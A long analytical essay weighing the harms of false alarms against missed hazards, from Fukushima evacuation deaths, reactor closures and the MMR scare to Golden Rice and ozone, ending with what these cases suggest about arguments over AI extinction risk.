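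Japanese towns pay compensation when a panel decides that a disaster indirectly caused a death, for instance through exhaustion or interrupted treatment. Fukushima Prefecture has recognised about 2,300 such deaths, some due to the earthquake and tsunami alone. In Miyagi and Iwate, prefectures further north that suffered far more from the tsunami but had no nuclear evacuation, towns recognised roughly one indirect death for every ten direct ones. At that rate, Fukushima's 1,600 direct deaths would have led to about 160 indirect ones. This suggests that the nuclear accident and evacuation caused more than 2,000 deaths, unless Fukushima's panels recognised indirect deaths more readily. A research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi gives a lower figure, 1,232. Either number far exceeds the central projection for cancer.

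The cancer figure would have been higher if everyone had stayed. In the first days nobody knew how much more radioactivity would escape, and the wind could have carried more of it inland, so healthy people near the plant had good reason to leave. Moving frail patients without doctors or a destination was much harder to justify, because sheltering indoors for a few days would have given them some protection. Keeping people away for years needed a separate justification once officials had measured the contamination. Philip Thomas and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the radiation avoided did not justify the long-term relocation.

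### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

Japan stopped all its remaining reactors within about fourteen months of the Fukushima accident and burned more imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some of the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared regions to estimate how much electricity use fell when prices rose, and how many more people died in very cold weather when they used less heating.

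They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600. That is more than the deaths from the accident and evacuation combined, whether the evacuation killed 1,232 people or 2,300. The comparison depends on the national figure, because 1,280 is slightly less than 1,232 evacuation deaths plus 130 from cancer. The journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps this comparison in its text but not in its abstract.

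While electricity prices were rising, fuel was also expensive worldwide and the government was urging people to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. This adds to the evidence that the electricity shortage killed people, but makes it harder to say how many died because of higher prices.

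Japan's pause in nuclear generation was reasonable after an accident had shown that its regulator was weak. But Japan could have inspected the reactors least exposed to tsunamis first and restarted them sooner, or paid for poorer households' heating while it waited.

Germany had planned to abandon nuclear power, but in 2010 its government extended the reactors' lives. After Fukushima, the government reversed that decision and closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors within months. The last three closed in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha trained a model on hourly power plant records to predict each plant's output under given conditions, then used it to estimate what the plants would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

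In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the closures cost society $12 billion a year in total. In the 2022 journal version, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still from deaths due to air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to believe that the closures were worth it.

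Like the Chernobyl projections, this estimate comes from multiplying small risks by large populations rather than counting individual deaths, although there is better evidence of harm from air pollution at the levels Germans breathe. The model also assumes that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Some supporters of the closures argue that the phase-out encouraged that construction, in which case the estimate is too high. But once the wind turbines existed, Germany could have used them to replace coal plants before reactors.

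Closing reactors and burning more coal would be a risk-risk trade-off by Hansen and Tickner's criteria in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, because nuclear accidents are a real danger. TEPCO had clearly underestimated that danger, but the evacuation and the reactor shutdown appear to have killed many more people in Japan than the radiation did.

### Why Americans stopped ordering reactors

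Reactor orders in the United States collapsed years before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. This timing is evidence against the claim, made by many supporters of nuclear power, that fear after the accident ended reactor building in the country.

| Year | Reactors ordered in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 41 |
| 1974 | 28 |
| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976 | 3 |
| 1977 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 |

Utilities cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Before the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year, and utilities had planned for that to continue. Demand then grew much more slowly, while inflation and high interest rates made borrowing for a ten-year project very expensive. Utilities also cancelled many planned coal plants, which fear of radiation cannot explain.

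After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and required changes to plants already under construction. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that reactors finished after the accident typically cost nearly three times as much to build as earlier ones, not counting interest. On Long Island, a utility completed the Shoreham plant but never ran it commercially, largely because local officials refused to help plan for an evacuation.

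The two explanations also overlap, because safety rules were one reason for rising costs before 1979. In 1971 a court ordered the AEC to examine environmental hazards more thoroughly, and the Browns Ferry fire led to new fire-protection rules. Some of these rules corrected real faults. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision. Stricter rules can increase these costs, but so can poor management.

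Estimates of the harm done by fear of nuclear power depend on why reactor construction slowed. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang argue in a recent working paper that Chernobyl greatly slowed construction, and that Americans lost about 141 million years of life to the resulting air pollution. But American utilities had ordered no reactors for eight years before Chernobyl. The accident may have prevented a recovery in orders, but cheap gas and the cost overruns of the previous decade would have discouraged one anyway.

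### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear plants have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, each enough to supply about 300,000 British homes for a year. If Chernobyl caused 16,000 deaths, radiation at Fukushima 130 and the Fukushima evacuation 2,300, the total is about 18,400 deaths, or 0.18 per terawatt-hour. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour, more than 130 times as many. The highest estimates, 60,000 deaths for Chernobyl and 1,100 for radiation at Fukushima, raise the nuclear figure to about 0.63, and coal is still nearly forty times as deadly. The nuclear figures exclude deaths from mining and routine operation, which Markandya and Wilkinson put at less than 0.1 per terawatt-hour.

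The gap is smaller for coal plants with modern filters, and nuclear power has no such advantage over wind or solar power. The nuclear average also depends on a single accident the size of Chernobyl, and the world may have been lucky to have had only one. If five such accidents were to be expected, the first nuclear figure would rise to about 0.8, and it would take about 150 of them to match the figure for coal.

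The average number of deaths per terawatt-hour also leaves out other harm, such as the loss of whole towns, and is a poor guide to the worst accident that could happen. While the Fukushima reactors were out of control, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario in which people as far as 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave.

The safety rules may have helped to keep the death rate low, so a low rate does not show that they were too strict. Wellock reports that in the 1960s General Electric wanted regulators to rely more on emergency cooling and less on the containment building, the sealed structure around a reactor. One of its executives mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. The AEC softened its wording but kept the requirement. At Three Mile Island the operators cut back the emergency cooling, but the containment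 building held in most of the radioactivity. Chernobyl had no such building. Other rules may have made reactors much more expensive without making them much safer. Anyone judging those rules should also count the deaths from any extra coal that people burn because reactors cost more.

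## Which error has done more harm in the past

People have died from nuclear accidents and from the plant closures that followed. The cases from medicine and public health also include harm from both errors, so anyone can support either side by choosing examples. A systematic count would be more convincing, and researchers have attempted at least two.

### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle often say it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for proven examples. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", followed references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called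 a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner updated the review for the European Environment Agency in 2013.

A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. On the United Nations climate panel's scale, from which the phrase comes, "high confidence" means 67 to 95% confidence. To judge the evidence, the researchers relied first on international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and then on individual studies. The totals below come from adding up their published list.

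| Category | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The hazard exists and people or wildlife were exposed to it | 28 |
| Unresolved | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 |
| Risk defined too narrowly | The activity posed other risks | 7 |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
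| False positive | The case met both conditions | 4 |

One of the four false positives was the 1976 swine flu programme, which also led to more than 4,100 lawsuits and $83 million in compensation. Another was the American government's 1971 decision to have farmers plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to ruin the harvest as it had the year before. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather. The third was the warning label the government required on saccharin in 1977. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but through a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people. The fourth concerned food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects. The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and did not approve irradiation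 for another food until 1983. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. They argue that false alarms are rare, cause mostly economic harm, affect few people and are soon corrected. A false alarm can even be useful, as when doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms might be rare because regulators move slowly, companies can challenge them in court, and an agency that admits to a danger will be expected to act on it.

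Many of the critics' examples of overcaution were poor. Their lists included global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. A federal research programme found that acid rain had harmed high-altitude spruce forests in the eastern United States, though some critics had written that it posed little or no threat to American forests.

The four false positives give less support to the claim that false alarms are soon corrected. The swine flu programme ended within a year and the extra planting affected one harvest, but saccharin kept its warning label until 2000 and the pause in approving irradiated food lasted fifteen years. That pause may have harmed health as well as the economy, because irradiation could have prevented some food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could have achieved the same result, but this answers the objection only if farms and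 factories improved their hygiene.

### How the definition affects the count

Proving that something is harmless is usually much harder than finding evidence of harm. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. A definition of false alarms that requires high confidence of no harm will therefore leave many of them in the unresolved category.

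The effect could be large. The review classes 64 cases as real, unresolved or false positives. Suppose half of these dangers were real, and scientists could confirm seven in eight of the real ones but rule out only one in eight of the false ones.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists confirm the danger | 28 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 28 |
| Scientists rule out the danger | 0 | 4 |

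The totals would be 28 real risks, 32 unresolved cases and 4 false positives, as in the review, even though half of the alarms were false. The rates in this example are invented. The totals would also be the same if every unresolved danger were real, so the review's totals do not show how many of the alarms were false. Mobile phones were among its unresolved cases because few studies had followed users for more than ten years. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phone use was not associated with brain cancer.

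The best published criticism is that the review was also too quick to call risks real. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the review treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. In some cases, the review took the lack of a known safe dose as evidence of a real risk. Cox argues that such criteria could label even nonexistent risks as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

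A count of dangers that turned out not to exist will miss many overcautious decisions, because a risk can also be real but too small to justify the precaution. For example, the review counts benzene in Perrier mineral water as a real risk. Benzene causes leukaemia, but when Perrier recalled about 160 million bottles in 1990, American officials thought the amounts in the water posed little danger.

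The review also sets aside cases where reducing one risk increases another. That makes sense for nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978, American regulators required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, rather than banning nitrites. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals.

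Other trade-offs turned out worse. *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2008) argues that many supposed trade-offs were not real ones because a safer alternative was available. But if a government bans one pesticide and farmers switch to a more dangerous one, the farmers' neighbours are harmed even if a third pesticide would have been safe. The government could have avoided that harm, but it still belongs in the total.

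Hansen and Tickner also leave out the halt in American reactor building because no law imposed it. This omission may not matter much, since utilities had stopped ordering reactors largely for economic reasons. But the same rule would exclude any product that a company abandoned because it expected approval to be too slow or expensive.

### The MMR scare

Hansen and Tickner count only false alarms that regulators acted on, which excludes one of the best-known cases. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner class the scare as an unregulated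 alarm.

Many British parents took the precaution anyway. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 led to more than 1,200 reported cases and one death, and many of the patients were old enough to have missed the vaccine during the scare. The scare did not cause every outbreak. Hansen and Tickner point out that an earlier mumps outbreak mostly affected young adults who had missed the vaccine when Britain introduced it in 1988.

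A study of regulation can reasonably leave out the MMR scare, but an estimate of how much harm false alarms do should include it. The scare is known to have caused very few deaths in Britain compared with lead or asbestos. The scare also spread to other countries, where its effect on vaccination is harder to measure.

### How researchers chose the missed hazards

Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms are few compared with missed hazards, but they searched only for false alarms. The missed hazards come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the report that contains their chapter, and from an earlier volume published in 2001. In most of the cases in both volumes, people had ignored early warnings. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the 2013 report, counts only five of 34 case studies as examples of precautionary action. An editor chose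 the topics for the 2013 report with help from colleagues and scientific advisers. Cases chosen this way are good evidence that governments have ignored many sound warnings, but they don't show how often governments do so.

The 2001 volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions and received none they thought suitable. Companies had good reason to supply strong examples, so this is some evidence that clear false alarms are rare. But the editors decided what was suitable, and the standards for the two errors differed. The 2013 report's introduction lists bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, among the missed hazards, although Hansen and Tickner describe the evidence on it as significantly uncertain. In 2013, an alleged false alarm with such uncertain evidence would have counted as unresolved. The European Union has since banned bisphenol A from most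 materials that touch food.

The list of 88 alleged false alarms has its own bias. More than a quarter of the cases appear in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The review blames many scares on environmental and consumer groups, and the council has taken money from industry. If the council called many real dangers false alarms, that would be a reason to distrust its review, but only weak evidence about how often regulators overreact.

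A better sample would include warnings regardless of how they turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the sociologist Allan Mazur's 2004 book of the same name, describes a sample closer to this. Mazur judged, with decades of hindsight, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had collected in the 1970s. He found that 18 were true warnings and 13, or 42%, were false alarms.

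That is far more than 4 in 88, partly because Mazur counted warnings whether or not regulators acted on them. He also seems to have required less proof of harmlessness. For example, *True Warnings and False Alarms* treats the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia as unsupported, while Hansen and Tickner leave electromagnetic fields unresolved. But his sample omits dangers that nobody warned about at the time, which may include some of the worst missed hazards.

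Mazur looked for early signs that a warning was true. True warnings were more likely to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to appear when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. These patterns come from only 31 cases and have important exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides, was not working as a research scientist, and she published it soon after other health scares.

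### Products that never arrived

As with delayed drugs, nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a product that caution kept off the market. Golden Rice is a partial exception, because researchers developed a prototype in 1999. Lack of vitamin A can blind children and make them more likely to die of infections, and the rice could supply much of the vitamin A they need.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because approval of the rice was delayed. If each child who dies loses about 60 years of life, that equals roughly 23,000 deaths. They assumed that the rice could have been available from 2002, and that its use would have spread slowly at first, then faster, before levelling off.

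They also calculated how large the government's doubts would have to be to justify waiting. Their model assumes that approval cannot be undone and that officials expect to learn eventually whether their doubts are justified. Under those assumptions, waiting made sense only if officials feared extra costs of at least $199 million a year. This figure is inferred from the delay, assuming officials weighed costs and benefits as the model does, and is not an estimate of actual harm from the rice. Officials may have delayed for other reasons.

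Golden rice may have been delayed because it was not ready, as critics including the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the journalist Tom Philpott have argued. Each gram of an early version contained 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Versions with up to about 35 micrograms per gram did not appear until 2005, and breeders later had trouble with low yields. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation had slowed their work. Regulators assess each genetic modification separately, which made it very expensive to develop several versions at once.

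The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Suppose the yearly benefit would have grown by 1 unit a year, from 1 in the first year to 10 in the tenth, for a total of 55. If the rice had been ready five years later, the total for the same decade would have been 15. The estimated loss would then fall by about 73%, from 1.4 million years of life to about 380,000.

Critics also argue that vitamin supplements and fortified foods make Golden Rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that this would be true if affordable alternatives existed everywhere, but reply that vitamin A deficiency remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They cite a study that put the cost of using Golden Rice in India at between $3.10 and $19.40 per year of healthy life saved, much less than the alternatives. But children who already get enough vitamin A from supplements would gain little from the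 rice, so its benefit depends on how many children don't receive supplements.

Even 380,000 years of life is a large loss, and most products that never reach the market leave no prototype from which to estimate such a loss. Counting only visible victims therefore makes caution look less harmful than it is. Missed hazards can also have victims nobody can identify. A child whose intelligence was slightly reduced by lead from petrol, for example, looks like any other child.

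### When a precaution works

If a precaution prevents a disaster, people may conclude that there was never any danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later agreed to end it. Critics called ozone depletion a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk because scientists had measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica and traced it to chlorine from CFCs.

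The harm that the Montreal Protocol prevented is hard to measure. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and the midday summer sun could burn fair skin in cities such as Washington in about five minutes.

Without the treaty, the actual outcome would probably have been less extreme. Johnson & Johnson had stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, as the European Environment Agency points out, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols the following year. Other countries would presumably have reduced production once skin cancer became more common. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so people would have lived with the damage long after production stopped.

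The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs run to $300 billion or more, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs may have been needed, since some remaining faults did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women.

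Comparing countries suggests what would have happened with fewer Y2K repairs. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries that had done far less than the United States or Britain had no worse problems, and that it would have been cheaper to fix many systems after they failed. The comparison is imperfect because some of these countries relied less on computers, and many used software that its American makers had already corrected. Repairing the systems that ran banks and power grids was probably worth the cost, because one failure there could have caused many others, but checking every office computer in advance is much harder to justify.

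Estimates of the harm from missed hazards also depend on what would have happened otherwise. If a product killed 1,000 people and its likely replacement would have killed 600, allowing it caused 400 additional deaths. Without lead, refiners might have added more benzene to petrol to prevent knocking, which would have caused leukaemia in some people.

### Why a few large cases can decide the total

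Even a perfect count of past errors would not show which kind had done more harm, because the more frequent kind can do less harm in total. If a government raises 99 false alarms that each do 1 unit of harm and misses one hazard that does 1,000 units, the missed hazard does about ten times as much harm as all the false alarms together. If each false alarm did 20 units of harm instead, the false alarms together would do about twice as much harm as the missed hazard.

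The totals are especially uncertain when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme cases account for much of the harm. In a common model, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α makes extreme losses more common. The worst 1% of cases then account for a fraction 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of all the harm, which is about 5% when α is 3 and about two-thirds when α is 1.1.

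A small sample of past errors can be very misleading. Suppose 99% of errors cause 1 unit of harm and the other 1% cause 10,000, for an average of about 101. A historian who studied fifty of these errors at random would have a 61% chance of finding only errors that caused 1 unit.

Tobacco may be such an extreme case. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. By the early 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, but most governments did little about it for at least a decade. Many smokers died before that evidence existed, and others would have smoked whatever governments did, so official undercaution caused only some of the deaths. If earlier action could have prevented 1% of the 100 million deaths, that would be a million deaths, far more than all four false positives in the 88-case review caused.

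Caution may have extreme cases too. According to one disputed estimate, slower reactor building after Chernobyl deprived Americans of 141 million years of life, about a hundred times the Golden Rice estimate. Including or excluding one such uncertain figure could change which error appears worse.

### Which comparisons hold up

The 88-case review supports the claim that critics often call something a false alarm without good evidence, but not the broader claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards. Nobody has counted both errors in the same way, and Mazur's results suggest that false alarms are common among public controversies.

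Missed hazards have probably done more harm than false alarms where many people were exposed to a product, the damage was slow or hard to reverse, and people could have managed without the product with little loss. Tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs fit this description to varying degrees. If such a product is restricted needlessly, people usually only have to switch to a substitute or do without, while allowing a harmful one can injure people for decades. Hansen and Tickner similarly find that having alternatives limited the harm from the false alarms about saccharin and irradiated food.

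The comparison is much less certain for vaccines, drugs for deadly diseases, nutritious crops and cleaner energy, because giving them up exposes people to the dangers they protect against. A widely believed false alarm about a vaccine against a common and deadly disease could easily kill more people than a rare side effect that doctors overlook.

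## What past cases show about AI risk

Advanced AI may resemble both medicines and leaded petrol in some ways. It could help researchers cure diseases, but some of the people building it think it could also kill everyone. People who want to build it quickly cite past warnings that proved wrong, while those who want to slow down cite companies that insisted a dangerous product was safe.

### The argument from exaggerated alarms

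In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic in which people came to believe it would destroy society or the world. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Most alarms about important new technologies exaggerated the danger.
2. AI is an important new technology.
3. Alarms about AI therefore probably exaggerate the danger, and heavy precautions against it are probably a mistake.

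Andreessen's evidence about past alarms is the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old fears about inventions. The writer Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. A collection of failed warnings can't show what share of warnings failed. In Mazur's sample of 31 warnings, 18 were true. Andreessen himself accepts that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes.

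Past cases are a poor guide to whether a warning of extinction is sound. No technology has ever ended the world, but if one had, nobody would be left to record it, so every surviving record would look reassuring. A defender could point out that Mazur's true warnings were about limited harms, but most of the old fears were also about harms much smaller than extinction. Some Victorian doctors, for example, thought the motion of trains might drive passengers mad.

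The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the comparison with past technologies more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that benefits and harms come mainly from the use of AI, and that this use spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, since owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. A similar delay with AI would give people time to notice mistakes and correct them.

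Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge assuming that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* objects to treating the familiar case as the default. The harmlessness of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is evidence about a far more capable AI only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. The article quotes an old example by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a cautious planner of a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic when forecasting revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks, when designing the structure.

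In a reply to the article, one reader compared some AI scenarios to worrying that a bridge will make its traffic go a million times faster. Engineers do have to stop adding safety margins at some point, which depends on how likely each load is.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They write that there is "no useful reference class", meaning no set of similar past events to calculate it from, and no precise model. If they are right, nobody can calculate the probability from past false alarms any more than from past disasters. They could answer that they use past technologies to predict the speed of AI adoption, which researchers can measure. That is reasonable, but it means their historical evidence supports the claim that AI will spread slowly better than it supports the claim that AI will be safe.

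Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger of AI escaping human control to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. They want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI in the same way. The comparison leaves out that astronomers could keep measuring without making a collision more likely, whereas companies build more capable AI while the research continues.

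Even if most past alarms were exaggerated, precaution could still be justified, just as a smoke detector can be worth having even though most of its alarms are false. The argument against precaution therefore also needs the premise that the proposed precautions would do a lot of harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power, shut out independent safety researchers and leave many products dependent on the same model, so a single flaw could affect all of them. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience. They recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against attack, all of which would help whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They also cautiously favour releasing models openly, but concede that this could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people,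 harder to control. The choice between openness and restriction therefore still depends on how likely such an AI is.

### The argument from overconfident builders

The opposing argument is about the people who make a technology:

1. Builders under competitive pressure have often underrated the dangers of what they built.
2. AI developers are builders under competitive pressure.
3. People should therefore distrust AI developers' assurances of safety.

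Leaded petrol is a standard example. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how the industry ignored early warnings about it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have very often competed by cutting back on safety. Their examples are American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, and they say the problem goes away once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they do.

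Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give individual examples in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he called safe. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died when one of his engines exploded. The statistician Ronald Fisher disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, smoked, and died of colon cancer, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is 39% more common among long-term smokers. Based on that figure, the chance that smoking caused Fisher's cancer was 0.39/1.39, or about 28%.

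These examples show that clever people can be wrong about dangers to themselves, but not how often they are, because nobody has counted the engineers who judged their inventions correctly. Fisher did not make cigarettes, and Isaac Newton, whom Yudkowsky and Soares also mention because his alchemy gave him mercury poisoning, was not rushing to bring a product to market. The whole industries that Narayanan and Kapoor list are better evidence. The argument holds if enough builders underrate danger to justify an independent check, even if most do not.

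Competition can also reward safety. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most careful, became the leader in safety. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was set to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faces lawsuits, though Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much its approach will hurt the company. Four companies are a small sample, but it is plausible that competition rewards safety in this industry, because everyone can see a crash and usually knows whose car it was. The same essay contrasts this with social media, where companies have less to fear from causing harm because researchers still dispute what harm their products do. Some uses of AI will cause harm that is easy to see and trace to a company, as with cars, while the harm from others will be disputed, as with social media.

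A stronger objection is that many AI developers openly say their product is dangerous, which the makers of leaded petrol never did. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a sceptical review of the book, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really really badly". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

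Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these developers have grown used to risks no other engineers would accept. Bridge engineers, they write, aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. In another interview, Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25%, which is 10,000 to 25,000 times that limit. The comparison is not quite fair, because his figure covers what happens if anyone builds advanced AI. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals carried on, the danger might fall only slightly. The relevant number for Anthropic's own decision is how much its work raises or lowers the danger, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

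Some developers put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 25%, so they are not claiming that AI as a whole is safe. The assurances that most need checking are narrower ones, such as that a safeguard works or that a test cannot affect outside systems. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price applies a similar standard to outsiders. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing the fear of extinction as fearmongering without the expertise to rule it out. He suggests, as a crude upper limit, that a danger to the whole species should be no more likely than a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million.

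But distrusting an assurance does not make its opposite true, just as the flaw in the Brookhaven safety argument did not make the collider dangerous. People who warn of disaster can be overconfident too. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence and that they offer thought experiments and unexamined premises instead. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

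Too much certainty about an AI disaster, like Paul Ehrlich's about famine, makes little difference to the case for ordinary precautions, because a much lower chance of disaster would also justify them. It matters for extreme measures, such as Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that governments be willing to bomb data centres that break an international ban.

The two arguments from history are compatible. One is a reason to discount warnings and the other is a reason to discount assurances, so anyone who accepts both has to judge the risk by examining the technology itself.

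### Scientists who asked whether their work could end the world

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* identifies four cases outside AI in which scientists seriously discussed whether their own field might cause a global catastrophe. These are closer precedents for AI than trains or petrol. Physicists building the first atomic bomb wondered whether it would ignite the atmosphere. In the 1970s, biologists feared that combining DNA from different organisms would create deadly germs. Physicists examined the danger from the Brookhaven collider in 1999. Since about 2005, astronomers have argued over whether sending messages into space could attract hostile aliens.

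In some of these cases, people proposed a limit on the acceptable chance of extinction.

| Who proposed or accepted the limit | Danger | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project | Igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million |
| Physicists at CERN, near Geneva | Brookhaven collider | 2 in 100 million |
| Adrian Kent, a physicist who criticised them | Brookhaven collider | 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per year |
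| Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist | Advanced AI | Perhaps 2 in 100 |

Compton's limit amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Kent objected that the CERN group's figure allowed 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that nobody would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people. His own limit would be far lower still if it counted future generations. Aaronson's limit amounts to about 160 million expected deaths, though he offered it on the condition that AI would answer humanity's greatest questions.

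In a survey reported by AI Impacts, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 to 10%. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit, which he set even though he feared that the Nazis would get the bomb first. But the evidence for his limit is thin. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's memory of a conversation, and the physicist Hans Bethe later said there had never been any such probability, because igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

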